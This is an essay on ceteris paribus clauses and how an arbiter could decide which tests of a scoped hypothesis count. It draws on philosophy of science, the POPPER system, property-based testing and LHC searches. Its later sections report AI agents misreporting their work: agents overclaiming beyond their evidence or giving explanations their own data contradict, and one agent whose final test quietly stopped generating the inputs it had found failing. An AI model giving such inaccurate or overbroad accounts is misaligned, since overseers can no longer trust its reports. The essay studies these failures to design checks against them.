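Ceteris paribus clauses are hard to spell out partly because the exceptions often involve things the science has no terms for. Economists claim that if demand for a product rises while supply stays constant, its price rises. An earthquake or widespread irrational behaviour can prevent this, but neither "earthquake" nor "irrational" is a term of economics in the way that "price" is. Physicists can exclude every disturbing force in one phrase because their theory has a term for the total force, but economists and biologists seldom have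 an equivalent.

### False or trivial

Lange described the resulting problem as a dilemma. If the claim about prices is taken to hold without exception, it is false. Listing exceptions one by one doesn't fix it, because there are always more. Adding "unless something interferes" covers all of them, but then the claim seems to mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

Earman, Roberts and Smith argue that claims with a ceteris paribus clause cannot be tested. Suppose the hypothesis is that all Fs are Gs, other things being equal, and that some object is an F. It doesn't follow that the object is a G, because other things may not be equal. It doesn't even follow that it is probably a G, because the hypothesis doesn't include an estimate of how often other things are unequal. An experimenter could add the assumption that nothing is interfering. If somebody can check that assumption,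 it could replace the clause in the hypothesis. Otherwise, the test depends on an untestable assumption.

Lange answers that scientists in a field share an understanding of what counts as interference, even though they could not write all of it down. He contrasts this with a runner who claims she can run a four-minute mile and, after each failure, adds a new exception, such as "except on this track". Unlike the runner, economists have committed themselves to something, because they agree beforehand on roughly which disturbances matter. They don't mention that a comet might destroy all life on Earth, since that is too rare to affect how they use the claim.

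Earman and Roberts object that a whole scientific community could quietly change what it counts as interference as new data come in, while its members go on agreeing with one another. Astrologers also say that only qualified practitioners know when the stars' influence holds. The only safeguard Earman and Roberts see is to state a claim's content before testing it. Their worry seems stronger when the arbiter is a language model, because neither the proposer nor the test designer can look up in advance what the model would count as interference.

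Earman and his colleagues do not want scientists to discard every claim with an open clause. If an oncologist says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, they would ask for the reasons. The oncologist could answer that lung cancer is more common among smokers, and that normal cells turn cancerous at a higher rate when exposed to certain compounds in smoke. Researchers know how to test these definite claims, and the original sentence loosely summarizes them. On this view, a proposer should submit the definite claims, such as that two variables are correlated in a named population, within every group that is alike in certain listed respects.

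Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, takes the charge of untestability seriously but suggests that at least some of these claims can be verified or refuted "in the limit". Roughly, an investigator who kept gathering evidence would eventually settle on the right verdict, perhaps without ever knowing they had done so. This is a substantive answer to the charge, but it gives little help to an arbiter who has to rule on a single test.

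### Requiring an independent explanation

The dilemma's second half assumes that "interference" can mean anything that makes the claim fail. In 1995 the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a stricter meaning. They compared using a ceteris paribus clause to writing a cheque, because the user promises to explain every exception by a factor independent of the claim. If an exception is not explained this way, the clause is worthless.

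Their proposal has three conditions. First, the properties in the claim must be of a kind that can appear in laws. Second, every F must either be a G or be subject to some independent factor that explains why it is not. Third, the claim or one of these factors must explain at least one case. A factor is independent if it also explains some other fact that the exception neither entails nor causes. Neptune is independent in this sense because it explains both the odd motion of Uranus and a point of light visible through a telescope.

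The conditions are too easy to satisfy. Earman and Roberts apply them to the claim that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A wooden ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts, such as how the ball responds to heat. The same is true of every other sphere that doesn't conduct, so the absurd claim meets all three conditions. Earman, Roberts and Smith give a similar example, that white substances are safe to eat. Every poisonous white powder has a well-understood chemistry that explains the poisoning and much else. Schurz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo.

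Schurz also proved more generally that Pietroski and Rey's conditions require little more than a deterministic cause of the outcome, whatever it is, that somebody could identify independently. They don't require F to have anything to do with G. The conditions are also too strict for random processes. Most atoms of caesium-137 decay within 60 years, but nothing explains why one particular atom lasts longer.

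These counterexamples show that a claim can be worthless even when its defender can explain every exception. But they give no reason to let exceptions go unexplained, so an independent explanation still seems a reasonable minimum requirement for excusing a failure. However, this requirement lacks a check that F makes any difference to G.

### Invariance under interventions

James Woodward's account, developed partly with Christopher Hitchcock, provides that check. Woodward drops the open clause and asks over what range of interventions a relationship continues to hold. An intervention sets one variable to a new value, cuts it off from its usual causes, and affects other variables only through that variable. A relationship is minimally invariant if it holds for at least two values of the variable set in this way, and more invariant if it holds over a wider range. The claim about spheres fails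 this check because hammering a copper ball into a cube changes its shape but leaves it a conductor.

A stated range of interventions serves much the same purpose as the declared ranges in a scope declaration, and the arbiter can check a proposed test against it. It leaves open the background conditions, which are those the relationship does not mention. Economists expect their generalisations about choice to hold when prices and people's knowledge change. They do not worry that certain drugs or brain operations could make selfish people behave unselfishly, provided that this is rare. Woodward accepts this, so which background changes matter still depends on the purposes of the field. Lange objects that the minimum requirement is so weak that some accidental regularities would meet it.

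### Capacities

Nancy Cartwright accepts the exceptions but argues that laws describe capacities, which are stable powers that things carry from one situation to another. A magnet has the capacity to attract steel, but a paper clip near it may not move, because something else may be holding the clip down. John Stuart Mill made much the same point in 1836. He argued that a rising balloon is no exception to the law that heavy bodies tend to fall, because it still has the tendency and the air overcomes it.

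This explains why scientists use results from shielded experiments to understand situations outside the laboratory. Earman and Roberts object that it also protects laws too well from refutation. If other capacities can always intervene, including some that no theory covers, then any course of events is compatible with any set of capacities. Citing a tendency also doesn't explain what happened unless we know that the tendency was strong enough to matter.

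Defenders of capacities can answer this where there is a rule for combining them. Forces add, so we can calculate the effect of a magnet on a sinking ball. Under Stokes's law, speed is proportional to the net downward force, so if the magnet adds a steady pull equal to 20% of that force, the ball should sink 20% faster. If it sinks 50% faster, the magnet does not account for the failure. Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, argues along these lines that physicists have methods for dealing with disturbing factors and so need not list them in their laws. But a difficulty raised by Peter Lipton remains. To give a capacity definite content, we have to state the conditions under which it shows itself, and doing so brings back the original dilemma.

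### What an objector would have to show

The table lists requirements for a proposer who wants to use an open clause to keep a test from counting. None of these philosophers was writing about arbiters or about rewards for failed predictions, so the requirements are inferences from their positions, and they might not accept them.

| Position | Must the objector name the interferer? | Must the objector show that it was present? | Must it have effects of its own? |
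|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Yes, and it must be of a kind that accepted theory recognises | Yes, for instance by making a correct prediction that includes it | Accepted theory will normally supply some |
| Earman and Roberts | Yes, in the hypothesis, before the test | Yes | No, the stated condition is enough |
| Pietroski and Rey | Yes, but possibly only after a failure | Yes | Yes |
| Woodward | Only if the complaint is that the test changed something besides the intended variable | Yes, or show that the test falls outside the stated range | It must affect the outcome by a separate route |
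| Cartwright | Not to keep the capacity claim, but yes to explain the result | Yes, to explain the result | Yes, and where capacities combine by a rule, they must be the right size |

A bare "something must have interfered" does not explain a failed prediction on any of these views. Cartwright's view comes closest to allowing it, since a capacity can exist without manifesting. An arbiter who accepted the bare claim of interference as a reason to exclude tests would end up excluding any test the proposer disliked.

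An invented case from biology illustrates the requirements. A proposer claims that a new compound, K, stops the bacterium *E. coli* from growing at concentrations of 2 mg per litre or more, "if nothing interferes". K is supposed to halt growth without killing the cells. The test designer plans to add 10 mg per litre to a strain from a hospital, and the proposer objects that something unspecified about hospital strains would interfere. The arbiter should overrule the objection because nobody could check it.

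The proposer then names an interferer, an enzyme that breaks K down. This is better, and bacteria are known to resist some drugs this way. But other hospital strains may lack the enzyme, so the proposer has to show that this one has it, for example by finding that a cell-free extract from stock never exposed to K destroys K in a test tube. That result would also show that the enzyme has an effect separate from whether the bacteria grow, which would meet Pietroski and Rey's demand for independence.

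The hospital strain may also grow because K does nothing to any bacterium, and the proposer could still blame the enzyme, just as one could blame the molecular structure of the wooden ball. To rule this out, the proposer needs four cultures, two of the hospital strain and two of the same strain with the enzyme's gene deleted, with K added to one of each pair. If K works and the enzyme disables it, growth will stop permanently only in the culture that has K and lacks the gene. If K is useless, all four will grow. The proposer can therefore get the original test excluded only by running another test that could count against the hypothesis.

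Cartwright's view suggests also checking the size of the effect. Suppose the extract measurements imply that the enzyme in the culture destroys half of the remaining K every 10 minutes. Starting from 10 mg per litre, K would fall below 2 mg per litre after about 23 minutes, so the hospital strain should pause for that long and then grow. Starting from 40 mg per litre, the pause should last about 43 minutes. If the strain grows without pausing at either dose, the enzyme is not the explanation, even though it is present.

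If the objection passes these checks, the proposer can replace part of the open clause with the definite condition that an extract of the strain does not break down K. An arbiter can check this condition before any later test. It would not exclude a strain that survives by pumping K out of its cells, so the proposer would have to argue for that exclusion separately.

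## Deciding whether a test is admissible

When a declaration consists of checkable conditions, deciding whether a test is admissible depends mostly on taking steps in the right order. The procedure below combines steps that existing systems carry out separately.

1. The proposer submits the hypothesis and its scope declaration. From then on, nobody can change either of them for the purposes of this test.
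2. The test designer submits the inputs (for Stokes's law, the ball, the liquid and the container), the method of measurement, and the outcome that the hypothesis implies.
3. The arbiter checks that the inputs are in scope, that the hypothesis really does imply the stated outcome, and that somebody can carry out the test as described.
4. The arbiter records the ruling and the reason for it, and only then does anyone run the test.
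5. If somebody runs an excluded test anyway, the result goes into a separate log. It doesn't count as a defeat, but it may show whether the boundary is in the right place.

The designer has to state the implied outcome before running the test so that it cannot search the result afterward for something to call a failure.

Whether a test is practicable matters to the arbiter because POPPER's published figures suggest that an unfinished test can reduce the measured support for a hypothesis. POPPER converts each p-value into a factor, multiplies the factors together, and declares the hypothesis supported once the product reaches 10. In its run on the gene ZAP70, the third of four tests never returned a p-value. Huang and colleagues report a final product of 30.78, but the factors from the three completed tests multiply to about 61. POPPER seems to have given the unfinished test a p-value of 1,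 which halves the product. The result was still well above 10, but a hypothesis with weaker evidence could have missed the threshold because of the unfinished test.

The ruling has to cover the method as well as the inputs, because whoever runs the test can depart from what the arbiter approved. In one of POPPER's false positives, the design agent reasonably proposed checking whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The agent that ran the test instead checked how variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, white blood cells that may not make interleukin-2. It got a very small p-value and counted this as support. If the approved method is on record, anyone can compare it with what was done and void the result if the two differ.

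Software testing provides a reason to keep the log of excluded results. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write tests for programs. One agent, testing a function that rearranges arrays, found that calls with no dimensions to rearrange failed. It reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated such calls, so anyone with only that test would have missed the problem. Naziri and colleagues recommend that these systems record the inputs they exclude. For a hypothesis about nature, the most useful excluded results to keep are those from just beyond the boundary. If the formula still works there, the proposer has probably declared too small a scope, which may also count against its coverage.

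### Two rulings on Stokes's law

Suppose the proposer has submitted the declaration for Stokes's law, with its limit of 4.8 on the Archimedes number (Ar). The designer submits two tests of a steel ball 2 mm across, one in glycerine and one in water, both at 20 °C in a container 25 cm wide and one metre deep. The designer states that the hypothesis implies a speed within 10% of the formula's in each test.

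| | Glycerine | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Speed from the formula | 10.1 mm/s | 14.8 m/s |
| Reynolds number at that speed | 0.018 | about 29,500 |
| Ar (limit 4.8) | 0.33 | about 530,000 |
| Container width (at least 20 cm) | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| Ruling | Admitted, if the laboratory can measure well enough | Excluded |

In glycerine, inertia adds only about 0.3% to the drag and the walls less than 2%, so a speed outside the range from 9.1 to 11.1 mm/s would count against the law. The arbiter must then check whether the laboratory can make the measurement. The ball takes about 20 seconds to sink 20 cm, and the declaration requires timing accurate to 0.5%, or a tenth of a second. That is difficult with a hand-held stopwatch but easy with a camera. The designer must also know the viscosity to 1%, which requires a thermometer accurate to about 0.1 °C because glycerine thins quickly as it warms. If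 the laboratory has the camera and the thermometer, the arbiter admits the test.

In water the ball sinks at about 0.65 m/s, less than a twentieth of the speed the formula gives. The arbiter doesn't need to know this to rule the test out, because Ar is over 100,000 times the limit.

The water test also has a fault unrelated to scope. The formula gives the speed of a ball that has stopped accelerating. If Stokes's law held in water, a 2 mm steel ball would need nearly 40 metres to come within 10% of 14.8 m/s, and after one metre it would be moving at less than 4 m/s. Even a proposer who believed the law applied to water would not expect 14.8 m/s in this tank, so the test fails the implication check too.

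This also affects the declaration's one claim about cases outside the scope, that above an Ar of 25 balls sink more than 10% slower than the formula predicts. If the designer resubmitted the water test against that claim, its inputs would be in range, but the test could not show the claim to be wrong, because in a one-metre tank the ball would be more than 10% slower than predicted whether or not Stokes's law held. A quartz sphere about 0.12 mm across would be a better choice, because its Ar in water is about 30 and it reaches a steady speed within a fraction of a millimetre.

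### POPPER's relevance checker

A program can check whether Ar is below 4.8, but it is much harder to automate judging whether a hypothesis written in English implies a certain outcome. POPPER uses a language model for this. For each proposed test, the model produces a score R(h) between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly the main null hypothesis (that the relationship is absent) implies h, the null hypothesis of the individual test. If R(h) is below a threshold r₀, POPPER discards the test and the design agent must propose another. In a published run on the gene GRAP2, POPPER ran tests that scored 0.8 and discarded tests that scored 0.6.

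Huang and colleagues measured false support by shuffling the columns of their datasets so that no real relationship remained, then counting how often POPPER still declared a hypothesis supported. They had set the permitted rate at 0.1. The table shows the rate they measured with and without the checker, along with how often POPPER confirmed hypotheses they treated as true.

| Task | False support, with checker | False support, without | True hypotheses confirmed, with checker | True hypotheses confirmed, without |
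|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleukin-2 genes | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Interferon-gamma genes | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DiscoveryBench | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

On the two gene tasks, removing the checker more than tripled the rate of false support. With the checker, the system confirmed fewer true hypotheses. Some of the lost confirmations were presumably undeserved, because a system that accepts irrelevant tests will confirm both true and false hypotheses for bad reasons. But the checker may also have rejected good tests, and we can't tell from these figures how many confirmations were lost that way.

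Three of the researchers also rated 90 proposed tests on the checker's scale. They passed 77%, and the checker passed 85% (84% according to the paper's appendix). The correlation between their ratings and the checker's was 0.55, so the two often disagreed about individual tests. In a separate analysis of 128 failed runs, 17.2% involved a test that broke the implication, meaning it could come out positive even if the hypothesis was false. OpenAI's o1 assigned these labels, and people who checked 30 of the runs agreed with 93.3% of its labels.

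The scoring instructions may be part of the problem. They tell the checker to rate the strength of the evidence, the connection to a mechanism and the predictive value, rather than whether one statement implies another. In the GRAP2 run, the checker gave 0.8 to a test of whether the activity of GRAP2 and interleukin-2 rises and falls together across tissues. It gave 0.6 to a comparison of GRAP2 activity in tissues with high and low interleukin-2, on the grounds that this showed only an association. But the test it passed also shows only an association, since both genes are active in immune cells and could easily correlate across tissues without either affecting the other. The checker also rejected a test of whether GRAP2 correlates with other genes in the interleukin-2 pathway, although POPPER had accepted nearly the same test for ZAP70.

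All these results concern false support. POPPER requires that a test find nothing if the relationship is absent. A fair refutation requires the reverse, that the test find something if the hypothesis is true. A test can meet one condition but not the other. For example, GRAP2 might control interleukin-2 only in a cell type that makes up a small part of each tissue. A missing correlation across whole tissues would then be very weak evidence against the hypothesis. An arbiter could ask a model about this second condition in the same way. This should keep out unfair refutations, but that is an inference, because Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

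The models tested also date from 2024, and the choice of model made a large difference. On the interleukin-2 task, the false support rate of the whole system was 0.78 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.03 with o1. Today's models are far more capable, so a checker built on one would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone would have to measure its error rate.

### Validators in programming contests

Where the scope is a set of legal inputs, a program can do most of the arbiter's work. The contest site Codeforces has run a version of this for years. Hort and Moonen (2025) explain in *Codehacks* that once a rival's program has passed the official tests, a competitor can "hack" it by finding an input on which it fails. Competitors gain points for a successful hack and lose points for an unsuccessful one.

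Without a check on inputs, the easiest way to hack a solution would be to submit an illegal input, such as a list of a million numbers where the problem allows a thousand. Each problem therefore comes with a validator, a small program that enforces the limits in the problem statement. According to *Validators with testlib.h* (arsijo, 2018), a guide for people who write contest problems, Codeforces strictly requires validators, and even experienced problem writers make mistakes with test data, as happened at the 2007 world finals of a major university contest.

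Collections of tests that nobody has validated carefully can contain many invalid tests. *CodeHacker* applied its corrected validators to several public datasets used to train and evaluate AI programmers. Only 71.41% of the tests in CodeContests and 81.84% of those in TACO met the constraints of their own problems.

Illegal tests can also make a test suite look better than it is. After CodeHacker removed them from a third dataset, the share of wrong programs that the suite caught fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. Some wrong programs had been failing only because of inputs they never had to handle. The drop was small, but this dataset was already 99.66% valid, so there was little to remove.

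Most validators only check sizes and formats. A few have to check a guarantee such as "this network has a route that visits every point exactly once", which can be as hard as solving the contest problem. Human experts had to write or repair CodeHacker's tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems like this.

CodeHacker also requires that a trusted reference solution handle the input correctly before it counts a hack. This catches some bad tests that a validator misses. The arbiter of a new hypothesis doesn't have that second check.

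### Preconditions and discarded cases

Property-based testing extends the same idea to ordinary software. A tester states a property that a program's output should always have, and a tool generates many inputs and checks the property on each. Naziri and colleagues write such a test as

for every x in X, pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where f is the program, P is the property and pre is the precondition, which picks out the inputs the program has to handle. In a scoped claim, pre(x) becomes "x is in S" and P becomes "the error is at most ε". If an input does not meet the precondition, the whole statement is true of it no matter what the program does. Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Etna*, give the example of a search tree, a structure that keeps data in order. Inserting an item should leave the tree valid, but only if it was valid beforehand.

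The simplest way to enforce a precondition is to generate random inputs and discard those that don't meet it. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) warns that a high rate of discards wastes effort and can badly skew the mix of cases that remain. *Property Testing using QuickCheck* shows this skew in a test of whether inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. The tool generated random lists, skipped those that were out of order, and stopped early, after 75 usable cases. Of these, 38% were empty lists, 25% had a single element, and only 6% had three or four. Long lists are rarely in order by chance, so the filter had removed nearly every case likely to reveal a mistake.

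Tests of Stokes's law would have the same problem. Suppose a designer tests steel balls in water and picks diameters at random between 0 and 5 mm. Under the declaration, only diameters from about 0.016 to 0.042 mm are admissible, so about one ball in 200 would qualify, and each of those would be thinner than a human hair. The designer could truthfully report that every admissible test had passed, but would have learned nothing about larger balls in thicker liquids.

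An arbiter should therefore ask how many cases the designer discarded. The Python testing library Hypothesis fails a test if it can't find enough inputs that meet the stated assumption, according to *Details and advanced features* in its manual. A later version stops searching once there is 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs would qualify. Keles and colleagues found that some other tools don't report discards, so their users can't tell a thorough test from a nearly empty one.

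A better method is to build inputs that meet the precondition. *DafnyCert* (2026) generates inputs for programs in Dafny, a language that lets programmers write preconditions into the code. Filtering worked for simple limits on a number but not for restrictive conditions, such as an array of positive integers in strictly increasing order. DafnyCert therefore recognises common kinds of condition and constructs inputs that satisfy them. It recognised 88.3% of the 10,242 conditions in its dataset.

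*Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some sets a program can quickly check whether an item belongs but no program can quickly generate members at random. If a hypothesis's scope were such a set, an arbiter could easily rule on any proposed test, but the designer could struggle to find one within the scope.

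Who supplies the filter also matters. In one test that Naziri and colleagues describe, an agent sent queries to the database program PostgreSQL and discarded any that PostgreSQL rejected. This removed malformed queries, but it would also have removed any valid query that PostgreSQL wrongly rejected, so the test could never detect that kind of bug. Similarly, if an arbiter let the proposer's own model decide which cases were in scope, it would never detect cases that the model wrongly excluded.

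### Inputs close to the boundary

Ar is calculated from measurements, which have errors. The declaration allows the diameter to be off by 0.5% and the viscosity by 1%. Because Ar depends on the cube of the diameter and the inverse square of the viscosity, these errors and small errors in the densities can together shift Ar by nearly 4%. A ball with a calculated Ar of 4.7 might really be at almost 4.9, which is out of scope. The arbiter can be sure that a test is in scope only if the calculated value is below about 4.6, and sure that it is out of scope only if the value is above about 5.0.

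How to treat a borderline test depends on how suddenly the hypothesis stops working at its limit. The effect of inertia grows smoothly. At an Ar of 5.0 it adds about 5.2% to the drag, compared with 5.0% at the limit, so a 30% error in a ball's predicted speed refutes the law whichever side of the limit the ball was on. The arbiter can admit these tests with little risk to the proposer. Other boundaries are abrupt. If a hypothesis is about the strength of ice and the thermometer is accurate only to half a degree, a sample measured at −0.2 °C may be partly water, and the arbiter should exclude it. The proposer can state in the declaration how to treat doubtful cases.

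### Data that are only partly in scope

Sometimes a single test uses many cases, and only some of them are in scope. Physicists had this problem when they searched for dark matter at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together. Dark matter is unseen matter whose gravity astronomers detect. If a collision produced it, the particles would escape unseen, leaving a jet of ordinary particles or a photon with nothing visible to balance it. Instead of testing many detailed models one by one, physicists used an effective theory that treats the interaction as happening at a single point. The theory has an energy scale, Λ, and is reliable only when the momentum transferred in the interaction is below a cutoff related to Λ.

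*Limitation of EFT for DM interactions at the LHC* (2014) points out that the LHC is so powerful that the events used to test the theory may lie above its cutoff. *On the Validity of the Effective Field Theory for Dark Matter Searches* (Busoni, De Simone and colleagues, 2013) had already proposed ways to measure the resulting error. Its sequel, *On the Validity of the Effective Field Theory for Dark Matter Searches, Part II* (2014), calculated what share of events would fall below the cutoff. For at least half of the events to fall below it, the cutoff had to be above roughly 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) when the protons collided at 8 TeV, and above roughly 2 TeV at 14 TeV. The published limits on Λ were therefore unreliable for several types of interaction.

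*Review of LHC Dark Matter Searches* (2017) describes a remedy called truncation. For each value of Λ, physicists discard the simulated events whose momentum transfer is above the cutoff and ask whether the rest are enough to rule that value out. This lowers the number of events the theory is predicted to produce but keeps all the recorded data in the analysis. Physicists can't filter the recorded collisions in the same way because the dark matter particles escape, so nobody can tell how much momentum was transferred.

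Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory predicts 100 extra events for some value of Λ, and that the data rule out more than 40. Without truncation, physicists would reject that value. If only 30% of the predicted events are below the cutoff, the truncated prediction is 30 events, and the value survives. The method is cautious because it leaves out events above the cutoff, where collisions might well produce dark matter too, but it doesn't count wrong predictions about those collisions against the theory.

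Truncation still requires some judgement, because the cutoff is Λ multiplied by a coupling, an unknown number that describes how strongly the particles interact. The 2014 sequel considers couplings as large as 4π, which would put the cutoff at more than twelve times Λ. A claim to have excluded some value of Λ is therefore incomplete without the coupling that the physicists assumed.

An arbiter can use the same approach elsewhere, provided that the rule for dropping cases doesn't depend on their outcomes and somebody recalculates the prediction for the remaining cases. Suppose the hypothesis about ZAP70 included "in immune tissue", and the designer wanted to test it on data from the whole body. The arbiter could admit the immune tissues and drop the others. But the data might include only three or four immune tissues, and a real relationship could easily fail to show up in so few. The arbiter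 would then have to recheck the implication, and would probably conclude that a missing correlation in the reduced data no longer counted against the hypothesis.

### Programs, models and people as arbiters

A program is the best way to check numerical conditions, because the proposer and the designer can both run it before they submit anything and get the same answer. It can't evaluate an implication stated in English or check whether the liquid in a jar is still.

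A language model can attempt the first of these. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) compare two ways of using a model on a related question, whether the tests for a programming task contradict its description. They altered the tests for real tasks to create contradictions. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the majority of five votes and missed the conflict in 39.8% of the altered tasks. SpecGuard uses the same model to translate the description and the tests separately into the formal language Lean, then looks for a proof that no program could satisfy both. It missed the conflict in 8.1% of the altered tasks.

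That comparison makes SpecGuard look better than it is, because SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" in 34.9% of runs and the judge never did. As a result, SpecGuard caught about 57% of conflicts, slightly fewer than the judge's 60%. It also raised more false alarms on unaltered tasks (6.0% against 2.3%). Its proofs depend on accurate translations, and when the researchers audited 60 translations by hand, 52 were faithful to the original task. Still, an "inconclusive" result is much more useful than a wrong answer, because somebody can follow it up.

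An arbiter should have the same option. If the designer's description of the test is unclear, the designer can supply more detail. If the declaration is unclear, the arbiter should probably admit the test by default, much as courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Otherwise a proposer could protect a hypothesis by describing its scope vaguely. Under this rule, some true hypotheses will fail tests that may fall outside their scope, but their proposers could have avoided that by declaring the scope more carefully.

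People are not always reliable arbiters either. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent look for bugs in 100 Python packages, and two of them independently judged 50 of its reports. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, they accepted 56% of the reports as real bugs. Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent on a different set of programs. Their two raters settled their criteria beforehand, and their agreement was 0.69. They judged 9 of 30 sampled failures to be real, and 4 of 30 with a second system. The people who rated POPPER's tests also agreed much more closely after discussing a shared set of examples. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but human arbiters seem to need written criteria about as much as models do.

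Some disputes depend on what the author of a program intended. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built tested whether a calendar function always puts Easter on a Sunday, and found years in which it did not under the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that the function was behaving as intended because the calendar systems differ, though they agreed that the behavior was confusing. They may well have been right, but they were in the same position as a proposer who decides the scope of a hypothesis after it has failed a test. A written precondition would have settled the question before the agent ran the test.

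Human arbiters are also slow. The nine experts who tested hypotheses for comparison with POPPER took almost ten times as long. A system that produces thousands of tests can therefore send only a few to people. The best ones to send are probably those that a model finds inconclusive and a random sample of those it has excluded, because mistaken exclusions would otherwise go unnoticed.

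## AI systems that claim more than they tested

An arbiter can apply only the scope that a proposer wrote down. When nobody requires a stated scope, AI systems often state a result more broadly than their evidence allows. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that tried a few ways of using signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had tested only a handful of signals, and a single working one would refute its claim.

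### Muons and electrons in ice

The most detailed study of this problem comes from particle physics. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) gave AI agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons, their lighter relatives. Both particles give off light when they travel through ice faster than light does. The agents could run simulations of 50 events each, and in every event a single 40 GeV particle passed 10 to 25 metres from the detector.

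A muon travels in a long straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its path sends light straight to the detector. That light arrives first, within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A smaller number of photons arrive later, some because they were scattered and others because they came from electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

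Eulig's preferred measure is the early fraction, calculated for each event:

f_early(W) = (photons arriving within W of the first photon) / (all photons detected)

With W at about 1 nanosecond, it is higher for muons because their light starts sharply. In one agent's runs, it averaged 0.365 for muons at both 10 m and 20 m, and for electrons it averaged 0.170 at 10 m and 0.200 at 20 m. At 25 m only about four photons arrive per event, so 50 events are too few to show a reliable difference.

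The main alternative is the spread, σ, the standard deviation of the arrival times within an event. It separates muons from electrons at 20 m, where the muons' spread is larger by roughly 2 to 4 nanoseconds. It fails at 10 m, because the muon's narrow peak plus a few late photons is about as wide as the electron's flash. Farther away, fewer photons arrive, so the late ones count for more and the muon's spread becomes larger than the electron's. Even at 10 m, removing the last 5% of photons from each event cuts the muons' average spread from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds.

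### Seven right-looking results with wrong explanations

Eulig ran 28 episodes, each with one agent working from a prompt to a final report without human help. Twenty used Claude Opus 4.6, four used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how many ended with what Eulig calls a correct answer and a wrong mechanism. In these episodes, the agent's result held up when Eulig re-ran the agent's method on the data it had presented as evidence, but either its explanation contradicted its own data or its claim covered conditions that the data did not support.

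| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question, and a free choice of distances | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | Fixed distances of 10, 20 and 25 m, and five compulsory steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The early fraction, with its formula and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Both measures, with a partly correct statement about the spread and a false one about early light | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

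The three Claude agents that went wrong under prompt A all noticed that early light matters, but they counted photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range instead of in a fixed nanosecond. At 10 m this gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which the agents explained by saying that the electron's compact shower makes a sharper start. But the electron events had about eight times as many photons, so a rare late photon often stretched the time range and pushed most of the others into its first quarter. By 25 m, where the photon counts were similar, the value was 0.51 for both particles. With a fixed window of 1 nanosecond, muons have the sharper start in the same events (0.37 against 0.17 at 10 m).

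The Claude agent in episode 19 had prompt D, which falsely suggested that more of the electrons' light comes early. The agent checked this and rejected it, as did the other four Claude agents with that prompt. It then chose the spread as its best measure and said that the geometry of the muon's track produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, but its own results at 10 m were 6.73 for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

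All three Gemini cases also relied on the spread. One Gemini 2.5 Flash agent argued that electrons have the wider spread at every distance, which was true of its data at 10 m but false at 20 and 25 m. Another noticed that the order had reversed at 25 m, blamed scattered light, and still called the spread a robust indicator. Under prompt A, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the spread separated the particles almost completely at 10 m, but it scored 0.56 there on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Eulig counted that case as an ordinary failure because the result itself was wrong.

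Prompt B is relevant to scope declarations because it made the agents write down how each conclusion might fail at another distance. None of the five Claude agents gave a wrong mechanism under it. But four of them abandoned timing, three for a simple photon count and one for a general statistical classifier, and none of the four offered a mechanism for its final choice. Part of the improvement therefore came from claiming less. Both Gemini agents went wrong under the same prompt.

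### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a check that somebody other than the agent can carry out:

1. Identify the agent's explanation of why its measure separates the two groups.
2. Turn the explanation into a prediction of which group will score higher under a neighbouring condition that the agent did not use when proposing the measure.
3. Look up the data for that condition, or run one more simulation.
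4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

The Gemini agent that expected electrons to have the wider spread everywhere thus predicted a wider spread for electrons at 20 m. Its own data gave 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons, so the check flags the claim. The check flags four of the seven cases and misses the three Claude agents under prompt A. To catch those, Eulig recalculated the early fraction with a fixed window, which requires already knowing a sound measure.

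Eulig built both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching seven out of seven shows only that the checks fit those episodes. The regime-shift check can rule out a mechanism but not confirm it, since a wrong mechanism can make correct predictions at every distance tested.

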